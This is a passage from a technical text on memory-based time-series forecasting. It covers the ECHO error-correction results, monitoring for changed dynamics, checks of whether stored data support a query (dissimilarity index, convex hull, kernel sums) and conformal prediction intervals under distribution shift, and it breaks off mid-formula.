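The main experiment covered five foundation models and nine datasets, with forecasts of 64 steps. ECHO reduced the squared error in all 45 combinations, by 9.26% on average. In a separate test with one of the models, TimesFM 2.5, on forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, the error fell in 34 of 36 cases. It rose slightly in the other two, both long forecasts on Electricity.

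Neither branch was as reliable alone. The table gives squared errors for TimesFM 2.5 on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | No correction | Analogues only | Past errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer) | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.346 |
| PEMS08 (road traffic) | 0.097 | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Weather | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.122 | 0.124 |

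Analogues worsened the traffic forecasts, and learning from past errors worsened those for Exchange and ETTh1. The average error over all nine datasets still fell by about 4% with analogues alone, 3% with past errors alone and 6.6% with both. Two simpler retrieval methods raised the error on Electricity from 0.120 to 0.127, and one of them raised it on Exchange from 0.059 to 0.074.

Exchange also shows why the weights should follow recent performance. With a second foundation model, Chronos-2, the error was 0.060 before correction. Weights chosen on earlier data and held fixed raised it to 0.084, while weights updated from recent errors lowered it to 0.058. Over six datasets, updating improved the average error by less than 1%, and fixed weights did better on several.

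ECHO never changes its catalogue after training. If old futures stop applying, ECHO can give the analogue branch less weight, but it cannot remove those futures or add newer ones.

### Detecting a changed rule

If someone had closed the valve a moment ago, the query would still be 5 and the catalogue would be unchanged. Any score computed from the query and the catalogue alone, such as a distance, a density or the output of a neural network, is therefore the same whether or not the valve was closed. Only an outcome observed after the change can distinguish the two cases. Unusual inputs may accompany a change of rule, as when a heat wave damages a machine, but a check on the inputs then detects the heat wave and not the damage.

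In a time series, the recent window already contains some of these outcomes, because each value in it followed the one before. A user can compare these transitions with the catalogue before making the next forecast.

The simplest monitor is a running average of recent forecast errors. Suppose the forecasts were unbiased before the change, which then shifts their average error by $\delta$. If single errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and are independent, the average of $n$ errors should lie three standard errors from zero once

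$$n \geq \left(\frac{3\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

A shift as large as the noise takes about 9 forecasts to detect, and a shift half as large takes 36. Long forecasts delay detection because nobody can score them until their outcomes are known, which takes 64 days for a 64-day exchange rate forecast. Successive long forecasts also overlap, so their errors are correlated and the formula underestimates how many forecasts are needed. One-step forecasts made only for monitoring give an earlier warning.

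Errors may also grow because the system has become more volatile or moved to a region with few stored states. ECHO accounts for volatility in two of its three weighting rules by dividing each error by the error of a no-change forecast.

To rule out poor coverage, a user can compare old and recent successors at matched states. This means taking only recent transitions that have close neighbours in the older data, and forecasting each of them from the older data alone. Suppose growth in the running example has slowed from a tenth to a twentieth:

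| State | Old successor | Recent successor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 6.3 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 8.4 | −0.4 |

The states match exactly, so coverage cannot explain the differences. The differences increase in proportion to the state, which suggests slower growth rather than a fixed drop. With noisy data, running the same comparison between two older periods shows how large the differences are when the rule has not changed.

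When close neighbours have different futures, a variable may be missing or the distance may be unsuitable. A change that came after the last stored transition won't produce this disagreement, because all the stored successors follow the old rule. Once the catalogue contains both old and new behaviour, the order of the successors helps to distinguish the causes. At a state of 5, the sequence 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 suggests a lasting change, while 5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 5.5, 4.5 suggests a variable that switches back and forth. If adding level or trend to the distance removes the disagreement, the original distance was unsuitable.

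Few forecasting systems use such evidence to revise their catalogues. Nguyen and colleagues found that most retrieval systems build the catalogue once and then only search it. Of the newer systems they reviewed, in which an AI agent decides what to store, only one revised its store after deployment. Another adjusted its confidence in stored entries but never removed any. No benchmark yet tests these storage decisions separately from forecast accuracy.

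Discarding old transitions also has a drawback. Keeping only the latest year of a ten-year record removes nine tenths of the catalogue, including cases that would be useful again if the old rule returned. Giving old transitions less weight keeps them available, but the forecast remains partly wrong for as long as the new rule lasts.

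## Measuring whether the stored data support a query

A user can measure data coverage before relying on a forecast, because the measurement needs only the query and the stored states. It cannot detect a changed rule, because the change alters neither of these. The simplest check takes two comparisons per variable, while the most thorough one requires cross-validation, which repeatedly hides part of the stored data and predicts it from the rest.

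### Ranges and distance from the centre

The cheapest check compares each variable of the query with the smallest and largest stored values of that variable. Write $x_{ij}$ for variable $j$ of the $i$-th stored state. The query passes if

$$\min_i x_{ij} \;\leq\; q_j \;\leq\; \max_i x_{ij} \quad \text{for every } j$$

In the running example, a query of 5 passes the check and a query of 15 fails. The check catches a record temperature but misses a new combination of ordinary values. If the stored weather data contain only hot dry days and cool humid ones, a hot humid day still passes. A query in a gap between clusters of stored states also passes.

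With many variables, the check also flags ordinary queries. Suppose the catalogue's $n$ states and the query are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. For any one variable, each of the $n + 1$ values is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the query falls outside the stored range with probability $2/(n+1)$. For 1,000 stored states this is 0.2%, but with 100 independent variables the chance that at least one is out of range is 18%.

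The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. With $\mu$ for the mean of the stored states and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, it is

$$D(q) = \sqrt{(q-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (q-\mu)}$$

For a single variable, the Mahalanobis distance $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the query and the mean of the stored states, which is 0.17 for a query at 5 and 3.14 for a query at 15. With several variables, it also accounts for their correlations, so a hot, humid day gets a large value if heat and humidity usually move in opposite directions. Leverage, $\frac{1}{n} + \frac{D^2}{n-1}$, uses the same distance to measure how strongly a linear regression would have to extrapolate. The leverage of a stored state never exceeds 1, and the highest in the running example is 0.35, whereas a query at 15 has a leverage of 1.19.

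Mahalanobis distance is measured from the mean of the data, and there may be no stored states near the mean. If a river's records contain only droughts and floods, ordinary flow lies near the mean and its distance is close to zero, even though no stored state is close to it. The measure therefore suits linear regression better than a memory-based forecaster.

### Numbers the neighbour search already provides

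A memory-based forecaster already computes distances to make its forecast, so a check based on them takes almost no extra computation. One such check is the distance $r_k(q)$ from the query to the $k$-th nearest stored state. In the running example, the third neighbour is 1 away from a query of 5 and 7 away from a query of 15. The distance is large in gaps within the data as well as beyond their edge. With $k$ above 1, a single stray record next to the query cannot make the distance small.

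A natural way to judge whether a query is far from its nearest stored states is to compare that distance with the distances between stored states and their own nearest neighbours. This comparison is insensitive in high dimensions, because neighbours in regions with few stored states are not much farther away than neighbours elsewhere.

The raw kernel sum is the denominator of the Nadaraya-Watson formula before normalisation:

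$$S(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(d(q,x_i)/h\big)$$

The sum of the kernel weights, before normalization, is a soft count of the stored states within about one bandwidth of the query. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, it falls from 2.5 for a query at 5 to 0.000004 for a query at 15. Some programs subtract the smallest squared distance before taking exponentials, which changes the sum. They can recover the original by multiplying their sum by $e^{-d_1^2/2h^2}$, where $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest stored state and $h$ is the bandwidth.

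The effective sample size measures how many transitions contribute to the average. If $w_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th transition, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $k$ when $k$ transitions share the weight equally, and 1 when a single transition has all the weight. The table shows this value and the results of the other checks at three queries.

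| Check | Query 5 | Query 10 | Query 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the stored range | yes | yes | no |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.17 | 1.49 | 3.14 |
| Distance to the third neighbour | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Kernel sum, Gaussian, bandwidth 1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.000004 |
| Effective sample size, same kernel | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Effective sample size, three equal neighbours | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row is constant because equal-weight averaging always uses three neighbours, however distant they are. Effective sample size depends only on how evenly the weights are spread. If the catalogue held only the states 1 and 10, a Gaussian kernel would give an effective sample size of 1 at either stored state but 2 at 5.5, midway between them. The kernel sum ranks these queries correctly, because it is 1 at the stored states and 0.00008 at 5.5.

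Effective sample size also depends on the kernel. As a query moves away from the ten stored states, effective sample size falls to 1 with a Gaussian kernel, stays at 2.2 with an exponential one, and rises towards 10 with weights proportional to $1/d^2$. A value near 1 is a warning that one transition determines the forecast, but a high value doesn't show that the stored data support the query.

With a wide bandwidth, both measures can look acceptable even when the forecast is poor. At a bandwidth of 5, the query at 15 has a kernel sum of 2.3 and an effective sample size of 5.8, but the forecast of 8.6 is only about half the true successor. The user can still detect the problem by comparing the kernel sum with the sums at the stored states, which are all at least 6.4 for this bandwidth.

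### Convex-hull membership

To test whether a query lies in the convex hull of the stored states, a program looks for weights $\alpha_i$ that satisfy

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i = q, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0$$

*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats checking whether a query lies in the convex hull of the stored states as the first phase of a linear program. The program looks for nonnegative weights that sum to one and make the weighted average of the stored states equal the query. If no such weights exist, the query is outside the hull. There is one unknown per stored state, so the test takes a lot of computation for a large catalogue. It catches the hot, humid day that passes the range check, but it misses queries that fall in gaps inside the hull.

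In high dimensions, almost every new state fails the convex hull test. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues from theory and experiments that in any data set with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull of the existing ones.

The more variables a state has, the more stored states it takes for their convex hull to contain a typical query. Suppose a state consists of $d$ independent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. A typical query then lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of stored states, so it cannot lie farther out in any direction than the farthest stored state. The hull can therefore contain the query only if some stored state lies at least $\sqrt{d}$ out in the query's direction. A stored state's coordinate in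 that direction is also standard normal, so about one state in 1,300 lies far enough out when $d$ is 10, one in 46 million when $d$ is 30, and one in 10²³ when $d$ is 100. Having such a state is necessary but does not guarantee that the query is in the hull.

The shape of the data can have the same effect in two dimensions. Forecasters often represent the time of year as a point on a circle, so that late December is close to early January. A new point on the circle is outside the hull of the others, however close its neighbours are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point with a similar picture, and adds that high-dimensional data concentrate near their boundary even if the distribution has not changed.

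Balestriero and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against using the hull to test for novelty, and they say it challenges the use of this definition to judge how well a model will generalise. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull of the training images even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but describes the extent of this extrapolation as limited. A query's distance from the hull is thus more informative than whether it lies outside the hull.

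Engineers who optimise a fitted function face the same difficulty, because they need to keep the optimiser within the region where the fit is valid. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes that the hull may be too strict for this and describes an enlarged hull with a margin. Choosing the width of the margin is still the same problem as choosing a distance threshold. For a memory-based forecaster, hull membership is worth computing when a state has only a few variables.

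### The dissimilarity index

A distance threshold ought to come from evidence about forecast error. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a way to get one for ecological maps, where a model learns from a few sampled sites and then predicts everywhere else. Their dissimilarity index is

$$\text{DI}(q) = \frac{\min_i d(q, x_i)}{\bar{d}}, \qquad d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \left(\frac{a_j - b_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

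where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance over all pairs of stored states and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of variable $j$. The weight $w_j$ is the variable's importance in the trained model. For a random forest, they measure importance by how much the squared error grows when they shuffle the variable's values. In one of their examples, importance ranged from 1.5 to 12, so the same standardised difference counted eight times as much in the most important variable as in the least important one.

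In the running example, the average distance between stored states is 11/3. The index is 0 for a query at 5 and 5 ÷ (11/3) = 1.36 for a query at 15. An index above 1 means the query is farther from its nearest stored state than two stored states are from each other on average.

The threshold comes from cross-validation, which divides the stored states into groups called folds and predicts each fold from the others. For each stored state, Meyer and Pebesma compute the index to the nearest state in a different fold. They discard values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile as outliers and take the largest remaining value as the threshold. Queries whose index does not exceed the threshold form the model's area of applicability.

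Meyer and Pebesma's 2020 preprint used the 95th percentile instead of this rule. The threshold in their R package, CAST, has also changed. In a 2024 version, the source file *R/trainDI.R* sets the threshold to the outlier limit itself, capped at the largest index found in cross-validation. The package's R-universe manual, built in May 2026, still describes the threshold as the maximum without outliers. Mahoney (2023), describing a separate implementation called *waywiser*, gives the outlier limit as the threshold and mentions no cap.

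### How the folds decide the answer

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each stored state is its own fold. Every state in the running example is 1 away from the nearest state in another fold. This gives a threshold of 0.27, so the rule rejects the query at 15. If the folds are instead two contiguous blocks, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, the distances to the nearest state in the other block range from 1 to 5. The threshold rises to 1.36, and the rule accepts the same query.

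| Folds | Largest accepted distance | Threshold | Cross-validation error | Query at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.27 | 1.2 | rejected |
| Odd states, even states | 1 | 0.27 | 1.8 | rejected |
| 1 to 5, 6 to 10 | 5 | 1.36 | 4.7 | accepted |

The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors for three equally weighted neighbours. The last two rows both use two folds, so the difference between them comes from how the folds are arranged. The query at 15 lies exactly on the threshold, and the rule accepts it because it rejects only queries beyond the threshold. A query at 14.9 would fall inside the threshold. Without the cap on the outlier limit, the threshold would be 1.91 and the rule would accept queries up to 17.

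Acceptance means that cross-validation has tested forecasts made from equally distant neighbours, so its error is a relevant estimate for the forecast at 15. The forecast itself can still be poor. Here the estimated error is 4.7, and the forecast of 9.9 is 6.6 too low. Leave-one-out folds give a much smaller error of 1.2, but that error applies only within a distance of 1 from the stored states.

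Meyer and Pebesma refine the estimate by relating error to the index, using a moving window over the cross-validated states. In the two-block example, the states with the highest index are 1 and 10, each 5 away from the other block. Both have errors of magnitude 6.6, the same as at 15. The match is exact because growth continues at the same rate beyond the data. If growth stopped at 10, as in the reservoir with a spillway, the index and the estimated error would not change, but the true error would be 1.1.

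The folds should therefore resemble the forecaster's real task. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares the distances from each map location to its nearest sampled site with the distances from each hidden site to the nearest site left in training. It chooses the folds that make the two distributions most similar. For a map of plant species richness in South America, random folds gave an error of 24 species, while matched folds gave 33 for a model with the same predictors. The random folds mostly tested predictions at sites close to other sampled sites.

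If random folds separate consecutive hourly measurements, almost every held-out state has a near-copy one hour away, so the error and the threshold both come out too small. Holding out contiguous blocks of weeks or years gives larger values. A user can compare the distances between blocks with the distances from recent queries to the catalogue, and adjust the blocks until the two are similar. If real queries lie farther away than any held-out block, no choice of folds can show how large the error is at those distances.

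### Tests on simulated maps, and a count of similar states

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated maps of Europe, for which they knew the true value everywhere. They built each map from six real climate variables, sampled 25 to 100 random locations, and trained a random forest on 19 variables. The prediction error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was considerably larger outside it.

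With 50 sampled locations, cross-validation estimated an error of 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside. The index's correlation with the size of the true error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. A second case had 500 locations in 50 tight clusters. Cross-validation with random folds estimated an error of 0.019 and gave a small area, within which the true error was 0.022. Holding out whole clusters gave a larger area and an estimated error of 0.036, somewhat below the true error of 0.046 in that area.

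The index was less successful at ranking locations within the area of applicability. Across the 972 simulations, its predicted errors explained on average only 21% of the variation in the true errors. The simulations favoured the method because the response depended entirely on the recorded variables, so most errors came from poor coverage. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relationship in noisier problems and call the area a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

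They also acknowledge that the index uses only the nearest stored state, which may be an isolated one. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, address this by counting all stored states within the threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{LPD}(q) = \#\{\, i : d(q,x_i)/\bar{d} \leq \tau \,\}$$

With the two-block threshold, this local point density is 10 at query 5, 6 at query 10 and 1 at query 15. The count separates a query that the index accepts because of a single distant state from a query with plenty of support.

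Schumacher and colleagues compared the two measures on a simulated map of Europe with 100 sampled locations. They fitted the relation between each measure and the cross-validation error, then checked the predicted errors against the true ones. The density explained 74% of the variation in true error for random locations and 71% for clustered ones, compared with 57% and 40% for the index. Areas inside the threshold but with low density had errors above the cross-validation estimate. There is less evidence for the density than for the index, since it comes from one response surface and two samples. Predictions based on the density also greatly overestimated the error in places.

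In real data from South America, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but also a low density, so predictions there depend on a few similar sites. Nobody knows the true species richness across the region, so this example illustrates the measure but doesn't test it.

An average over the whole catalogue is a poor substitute for a measurement at the query. Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026), in *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, looked for early warnings in the memory stores of language-model agents, which save notes from past tasks for later use. They analysed 805 snapshots from 13 memory methods. In their main analysis, none of 14 statistics, including the average similarity between stored items, reliably changed before the agents' accuracy fell. Each statistic had at most 18 series, so the analysis could have missed a weak effect. The statistics also measured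 crowding among stored items, whereas a forecaster far from its data has too few stored items near the query.

### Detecting futures that leave the data

Distance checks can miss a system that leaves the catalogue partway through a forecast, because the rollout may freeze among the stored states. The stored transitions near the edge offer better evidence. Hide each transition in turn, predict it from the others, and record the signed error

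$$e_i = \hat{y}_{-i}(x_i) - y_i$$

where $\hat{y}_{-i}$ is the forecast without transition $i$. With three equally weighted neighbours, the running example gives these errors:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 to 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out error | +2.2 | +0.7 | +0.7 or −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.2 |

Between 3 and 8, the sign of the error depends on which of two equally distant states the program picks as the third neighbour. The errors at the two ends are three times as large, with the forecast too high at the bottom and too low at the top. Reporting only the average over all states, 1.2, would hide this pattern.

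The check also needs the direction in which the real system moves. At 10, the true successor is 11, beyond every stored state, while the forecast from the other transitions is 8.8, back inside the data. At 1, the system moves up into the data, so the inward error is a bias but not a sign that the system will leave the data. A user can mark regions where recorded successors move outward and errors point inward, and distrust any rollout from the step at which it enters one. For example, a three-neighbour rollout from 8 enters such a region on its second step, when it reaches 9.9, next to the stored state 10.

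In a continuous record, the user should hide the whole episode, not just one transition. Noise can also produce a large error at a single edge state, so the average error over several nearby transitions is more reliable.

The check becomes less useful in high dimensions because so many states are near an edge. If ten variables vary independently and uniformly, 65% of states lie in the lowest or highest 5% of at least one variable's range. The check also gives no warning of a sudden shock that carries the system out of a region when all recorded successors stayed in that region.

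### Distances that hide novelty

Each of these checks depends on how the user describes a state. Meyer and Pebesma point out that taking the logarithm of a variable does not change a random forest's predictions but can strongly change the area of applicability. In the running example, the gap between 10 and 15 on a logarithmic scale is the same as the gap between 2 and 3, and the index at 15 drops from 1.36 to 0.48. With leave-one-out folds and the 2024 version of the software, the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.59. The rule therefore accepts a query it rejected before, although the catalogue and the folds are the same.

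Normalising windows can make a novel query identical to the stored states. If each state in the example holds the previous and current values, every rising pair becomes (−1, 1) after normalisation. The query at 15 is then at distance zero from all ten stored states, and with a Gaussian kernel both the kernel sum and the effective sample size reach their maximum of 10. Every check on the normalised states therefore passes, whether growth continues or a spillway stops it.

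Importance weights can hide a new value in a single variable. A model learns importance from the record, so a variable that had little effect there gets a small weight even if it matters under new conditions. CAST sets negative importance to zero, which removes the variable from the distance. It stops with an error if a variable never changed in the record, like the position of the valve that stayed open in the earlier example. A user who then deletes that variable can no longer detect the first time someone closes the valve.

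Trained encoders carry a similar risk. An encoder trained to compress familiar video frames may give an unfamiliar frame a vector close to those of familiar frames, because its training never required it to represent the features that make the frame new.

A user can guard against this by running the checks with the forecaster's own distance and again with the raw variables, including level, scale and any variables the forecaster ignores. A range check on the raw level flags the query at 15 whether the forecaster uses the logarithmic or the normalised description. The raw checks will also flag queries that differ from the stored data only in irrelevant ways. If some past forecasts were for queries that failed only the raw checks, their errors can help the user tell whether the ignored differences matter.

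## Uncertainty estimates and rules for withholding a forecast

Many forecasters attach an uncertainty estimate to each forecast, and users may rely on it instead of checking data coverage. This is safe only if the estimate grows as the data become sparser. The neighbour spread, the usual estimate for a memory-based forecaster, may not grow.

### Spread among the neighbours

Neighbour spread is the standard deviation of the neighbours' successors. In the running example, the three neighbours of 5 have successors 4.4, 5.5 and 6.6, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The three neighbours of 15 have successors 8.8, 9.9 and 11, also with a standard deviation of 1.1. The forecast is correct at 5 but 6.6 too low at 15, even though the uncertainty estimate is the same for both.

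Suppose successors have slope $b$ around the neighbours and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Apart from the usual small-sample correction,

$$\text{spread}^2 \approx \sigma^2 + b^2 \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The sum measures how far the neighbours lie from their own mean $\bar{x}$. The forecast's bias depends on the distance from the query to $\bar{x}$, which is not in the formula.

With a Gaussian kernel, the spread can even shrink. At a bandwidth of 1, the weighted spread drops from 1.1 at 5 to 0.07 at 15, because one transition gets nearly all the weight at 15. The error there is 5.5, almost 80 times the reported uncertainty.

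Neighbour spread measures how much past outcomes differ, but not whether they are relevant to the query. It is still useful where the catalogue is dense. In the example of the unrecorded valve, it shows that similar histories were followed by different outcomes.

### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process gives a variance that does grow with distance from the data. Write $\sigma_f^2$ for the prior variance, $K$ for the matrix of prior covariances between stored states, $k(q)$ for the vector of covariances between the query and each stored state, and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance. The variance of the rule at the query is

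$$v(q) = \sigma_f^2 - k(q)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k(q)$$

Far from the data, $k(q)$ shrinks to zero and the variance levels off at $\sigma_f^2$. The length scale $\ell$ of the kernel, which plays the part of a bandwidth, sets how soon this happens. With a Gaussian kernel and a single noise-free stored state at distance $r$, the formula becomes

$$v(q) = \sigma_f^2\left(1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

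The variance reaches 63% of its maximum at a distance of one length scale and 98% at two. It then levels off, but the error may keep growing. In the running example, if the prior has the mean and standard deviation of the stored successors (6.05 and 3.33) and the length scale is 1, the true successor is 3.1 standard deviations from the forecast for an input of 15 and 31 standard deviations from it for an input of 100.

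Software usually fits the length scale to the stored transitions, which don't show how fast successors change elsewhere. Ten points on a straight line favour a long length scale. With a length scale of 10, the standard deviation at a query five units from a single stored state is only 47% of its maximum, even if a spillway starts operating just beyond the data.

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its models disagree, so the models must extrapolate differently. Training them on resamples of one catalogue makes their extrapolations differ only slightly. Suppose each model draws ten transitions at random from the running example, with repeats allowed, and forecasts by copying the successor of the nearest transition. The models disagree almost as much at 5 as at 15, and none can forecast more than 11.

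Ensemble members built on different assumptions do better. The constant, incremental and linear operators all forecast 5.5 from an input of 5, but from an input of 15 they forecast 9.9, 15.9 and 16.5. Running all three takes little extra computation because they use the same neighbours. The true value can still fall outside their range, and would be below all three forecasts if the population crashed above 10.

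| Uncertainty signal (standard deviation) | Query 5 | Query 15 | Size of the error at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of three neighbours | 1.1 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Weighted spread, Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 1.1 | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Gaussian process, length scale 1, no noise | 0 | 3.3 | 10.5 |
| Resampled catalogues, one neighbour | 0.7 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Constant, incremental and linear operators | 0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

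For the last two rows, the error is that of the members' average.

Uncertainty estimates from neural networks depend on assumptions in a similar way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) fits several methods to a toy problem with training data from only one interval. The methods include a Bayesian neural network and a repulsive ensemble, whose training pushes its members apart. All the methods give similar forecasts and uncertainty bands inside the interval, but the bands visibly differ outside it, where each method's built-in assumptions determine them.

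### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any forecaster's past errors into an interval with a guaranteed hit rate, the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The split version has four steps:

1. Divide the transitions into a catalogue and a calibration set of $n$ transitions.
2. Forecast each calibration transition from the catalogue and record a score, usually the absolute error.
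3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and let $Q$ be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Report the interval $\hat{y}(q) \pm Q$ for each new query.

*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) states that the guarantee requires the calibration transitions and the new one to be exchangeable. This means that every ordering of the transitions is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It therefore falls among the smallest $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the forecaster is.

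In the running example, suppose the odd states form the catalogue, the even states form the calibration set, and each forecast averages two neighbours. The errors are 0 at states 2, 4, 6 and 8, and 2.2 at state 10. For a miss rate of 20%, step 3 selects the fifth and largest of the five scores, so $Q$ is 2.2. A miss rate of 10% would require a sixth score, so the interval would be infinite. With $Q$ at 2.2, the interval is 6.6 ± 2.2 at state 6 and 8.8 ± 2.2 at state 15, where it misses the true value of 16.5.

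The guarantee does not apply at 15 because a query that far outside the data is not exchangeable with the calibration states. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over all queries. If 5% of queries are extreme and the interval misses the outcome for all of them, overall coverage is still 90% when the interval contains about 95% of the other outcomes.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) gives an example with almost no training points between 7 and 8. Standard conformal intervals stay narrow in this gap, even though they contain the true value at the intended rate overall. The paper adds a measure of uncertainty from lack of knowledge to the conformal score, which widens the intervals there.

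### Reweighting for shifted inputs

Prediction intervals can be corrected for some shifts. Suppose 95 of 100 calibration days were ordinary, with errors of 1 °C, and 5 were hot, with errors of 4 °C. A 90% interval uses the 91st smallest error, so it is ±1 °C. If half of next summer's days are hot, this interval will contain only half of the outcomes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses a similar example with two groups to explain why the standard quantile is too small.

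*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects the quantile by weighting the calibration scores. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability density of state $x$ among new queries divided by its density in the old data. Each calibration score and the query itself then receive the shares

$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(q)}, \qquad p_q = \frac{w(q)}{\sum_j w(x_j) + w(q)}$$

The query's own score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. $Q$ is the smallest value for which the scores at or below it have a total share of at least $1-\alpha$.

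In the temperature example, an ordinary day has weight 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and a hot day has weight 0.5/0.05, or 10. For a hot query, ordinary and hot calibration days each have 45% of the total weight, and the query has 9%. The 90% interval widens to ±4 °C and contains the errors of hot days.

The weighting correction reduces the effective sample size and makes the achieved hit rate more variable (*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, 2024). Here, the 100 calibration days have an effective sample size of only 19.

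As the old data get thinner, the query's share of the total weight grows. If only one calibration day in 100 had been hot, a hot query would have a third of the weight. The finite scores would hold the other two-thirds, less than the 90% needed, so the interval would be infinite. Where the old data have zero density, computing the weight requires dividing by zero. An infinite interval correctly reflects the lack of data, but software that estimates the weights may return a finite ratio, and so a finite interval with no guarantee.

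Weighting also assumes that the relation between states and their successors has not changed. Closing the valve changes that relation, but the queries still come from the same states, so weighting cannot correct the forecasts.

A more general correction uses the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) applies this correction to simulated physical systems. If the distance is 0.1, a 90% interval keeps a hit rate of at least 80%. If the two distributions share no states, the distance is 1 and the guaranteed hit rate is zero.

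### Intervals for time series

Successive states of a time series are rarely exchangeable, because the system may drift and neighbouring errors resemble each other. Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the miss rate used in step 3 after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With a target miss rate of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$, three misses in a row lower $\alpha_t$ from 0.10 to −0.035, so the next interval is infinite. The long-run miss rate is close to the target, but only because the intervals widen after misses.

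No method can avoid those first misses in general. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that a lasting guarantee is impossible without restricting how the distribution may shift. The forecaster must choose an interval before the outcome is known, so an unexpected shift can put the outcome far outside it.

Retrieval can make intervals more responsive to familiar conditions. *RareCP* (2026) looks up past forecast errors from similar situations and builds the interval from those. On a ten-dataset benchmark, it outperformed the strongest competing conformal methods for all four forecasting models tested, as measured by the Winkler score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses. Its advantage grew with longer calibration records, in which more error patterns repeat. Because the method is memory-based, it should do best with kinds of error it has already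 stored.

### Intervals that widen with distance

Plain conformal intervals have the same width for every query. Dividing each calibration error by an estimate of difficulty $u(x)$ lets the width vary. The interval is then $\hat{y}(q) \pm Q\,u(q)$, where $Q$ is the quantile of these ratios. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman, 2014) defines six new scores for nearest-neighbour forecasts and reports that they made the intervals much tighter.

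Whether the interval widens outside the data depends on the choice of $u$. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes a version that uses the neighbour spread divided by its median over the training data. This gives wide intervals where similar states had different outcomes, but the intervals need not widen outside the data, because neighbour spread doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are.

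The average distance to the neighbours works better in the running example with the odd and even states. At 10 the error is 2.2 and the average distance is 2, so the ratio is 1.1. The other ratios are zero, so $Q$ is 1.1. At 6 the interval narrows from ±2.2 to ±1.1. At 15 the average distance is 7, so the interval is 8.8 ± 7.7, and its upper end just reaches the true successor, 16.5.

The match is exact because all the neighbours lie on one side, where the error equals the slope times their average distance. The match would fail if successors rose more steeply beyond 10. The interval also depends entirely on the calibration state at the edge, because the interior states had no errors and so gave no information about how distance affects error.

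*Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) increases the conformal adjustment with Mahalanobis distance from the training data. This should widen intervals beyond the outer edge of the data, but points in a gap near the centre would still have a small distance and so receive only a small adjustment.

### Bounds from the slopes on record

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, explicitly state the assumption behind such intervals, which is that the rule is no more extreme outside the support than inside it. In the simplest version, the slope in each direction stays everywhere between the smallest and largest slopes found inside the support.

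For a single variable, write $f(x)$ for the expected successor of $x$, and $m$ and $M$ for the smallest and largest slopes. A query above all the stored states must then satisfy

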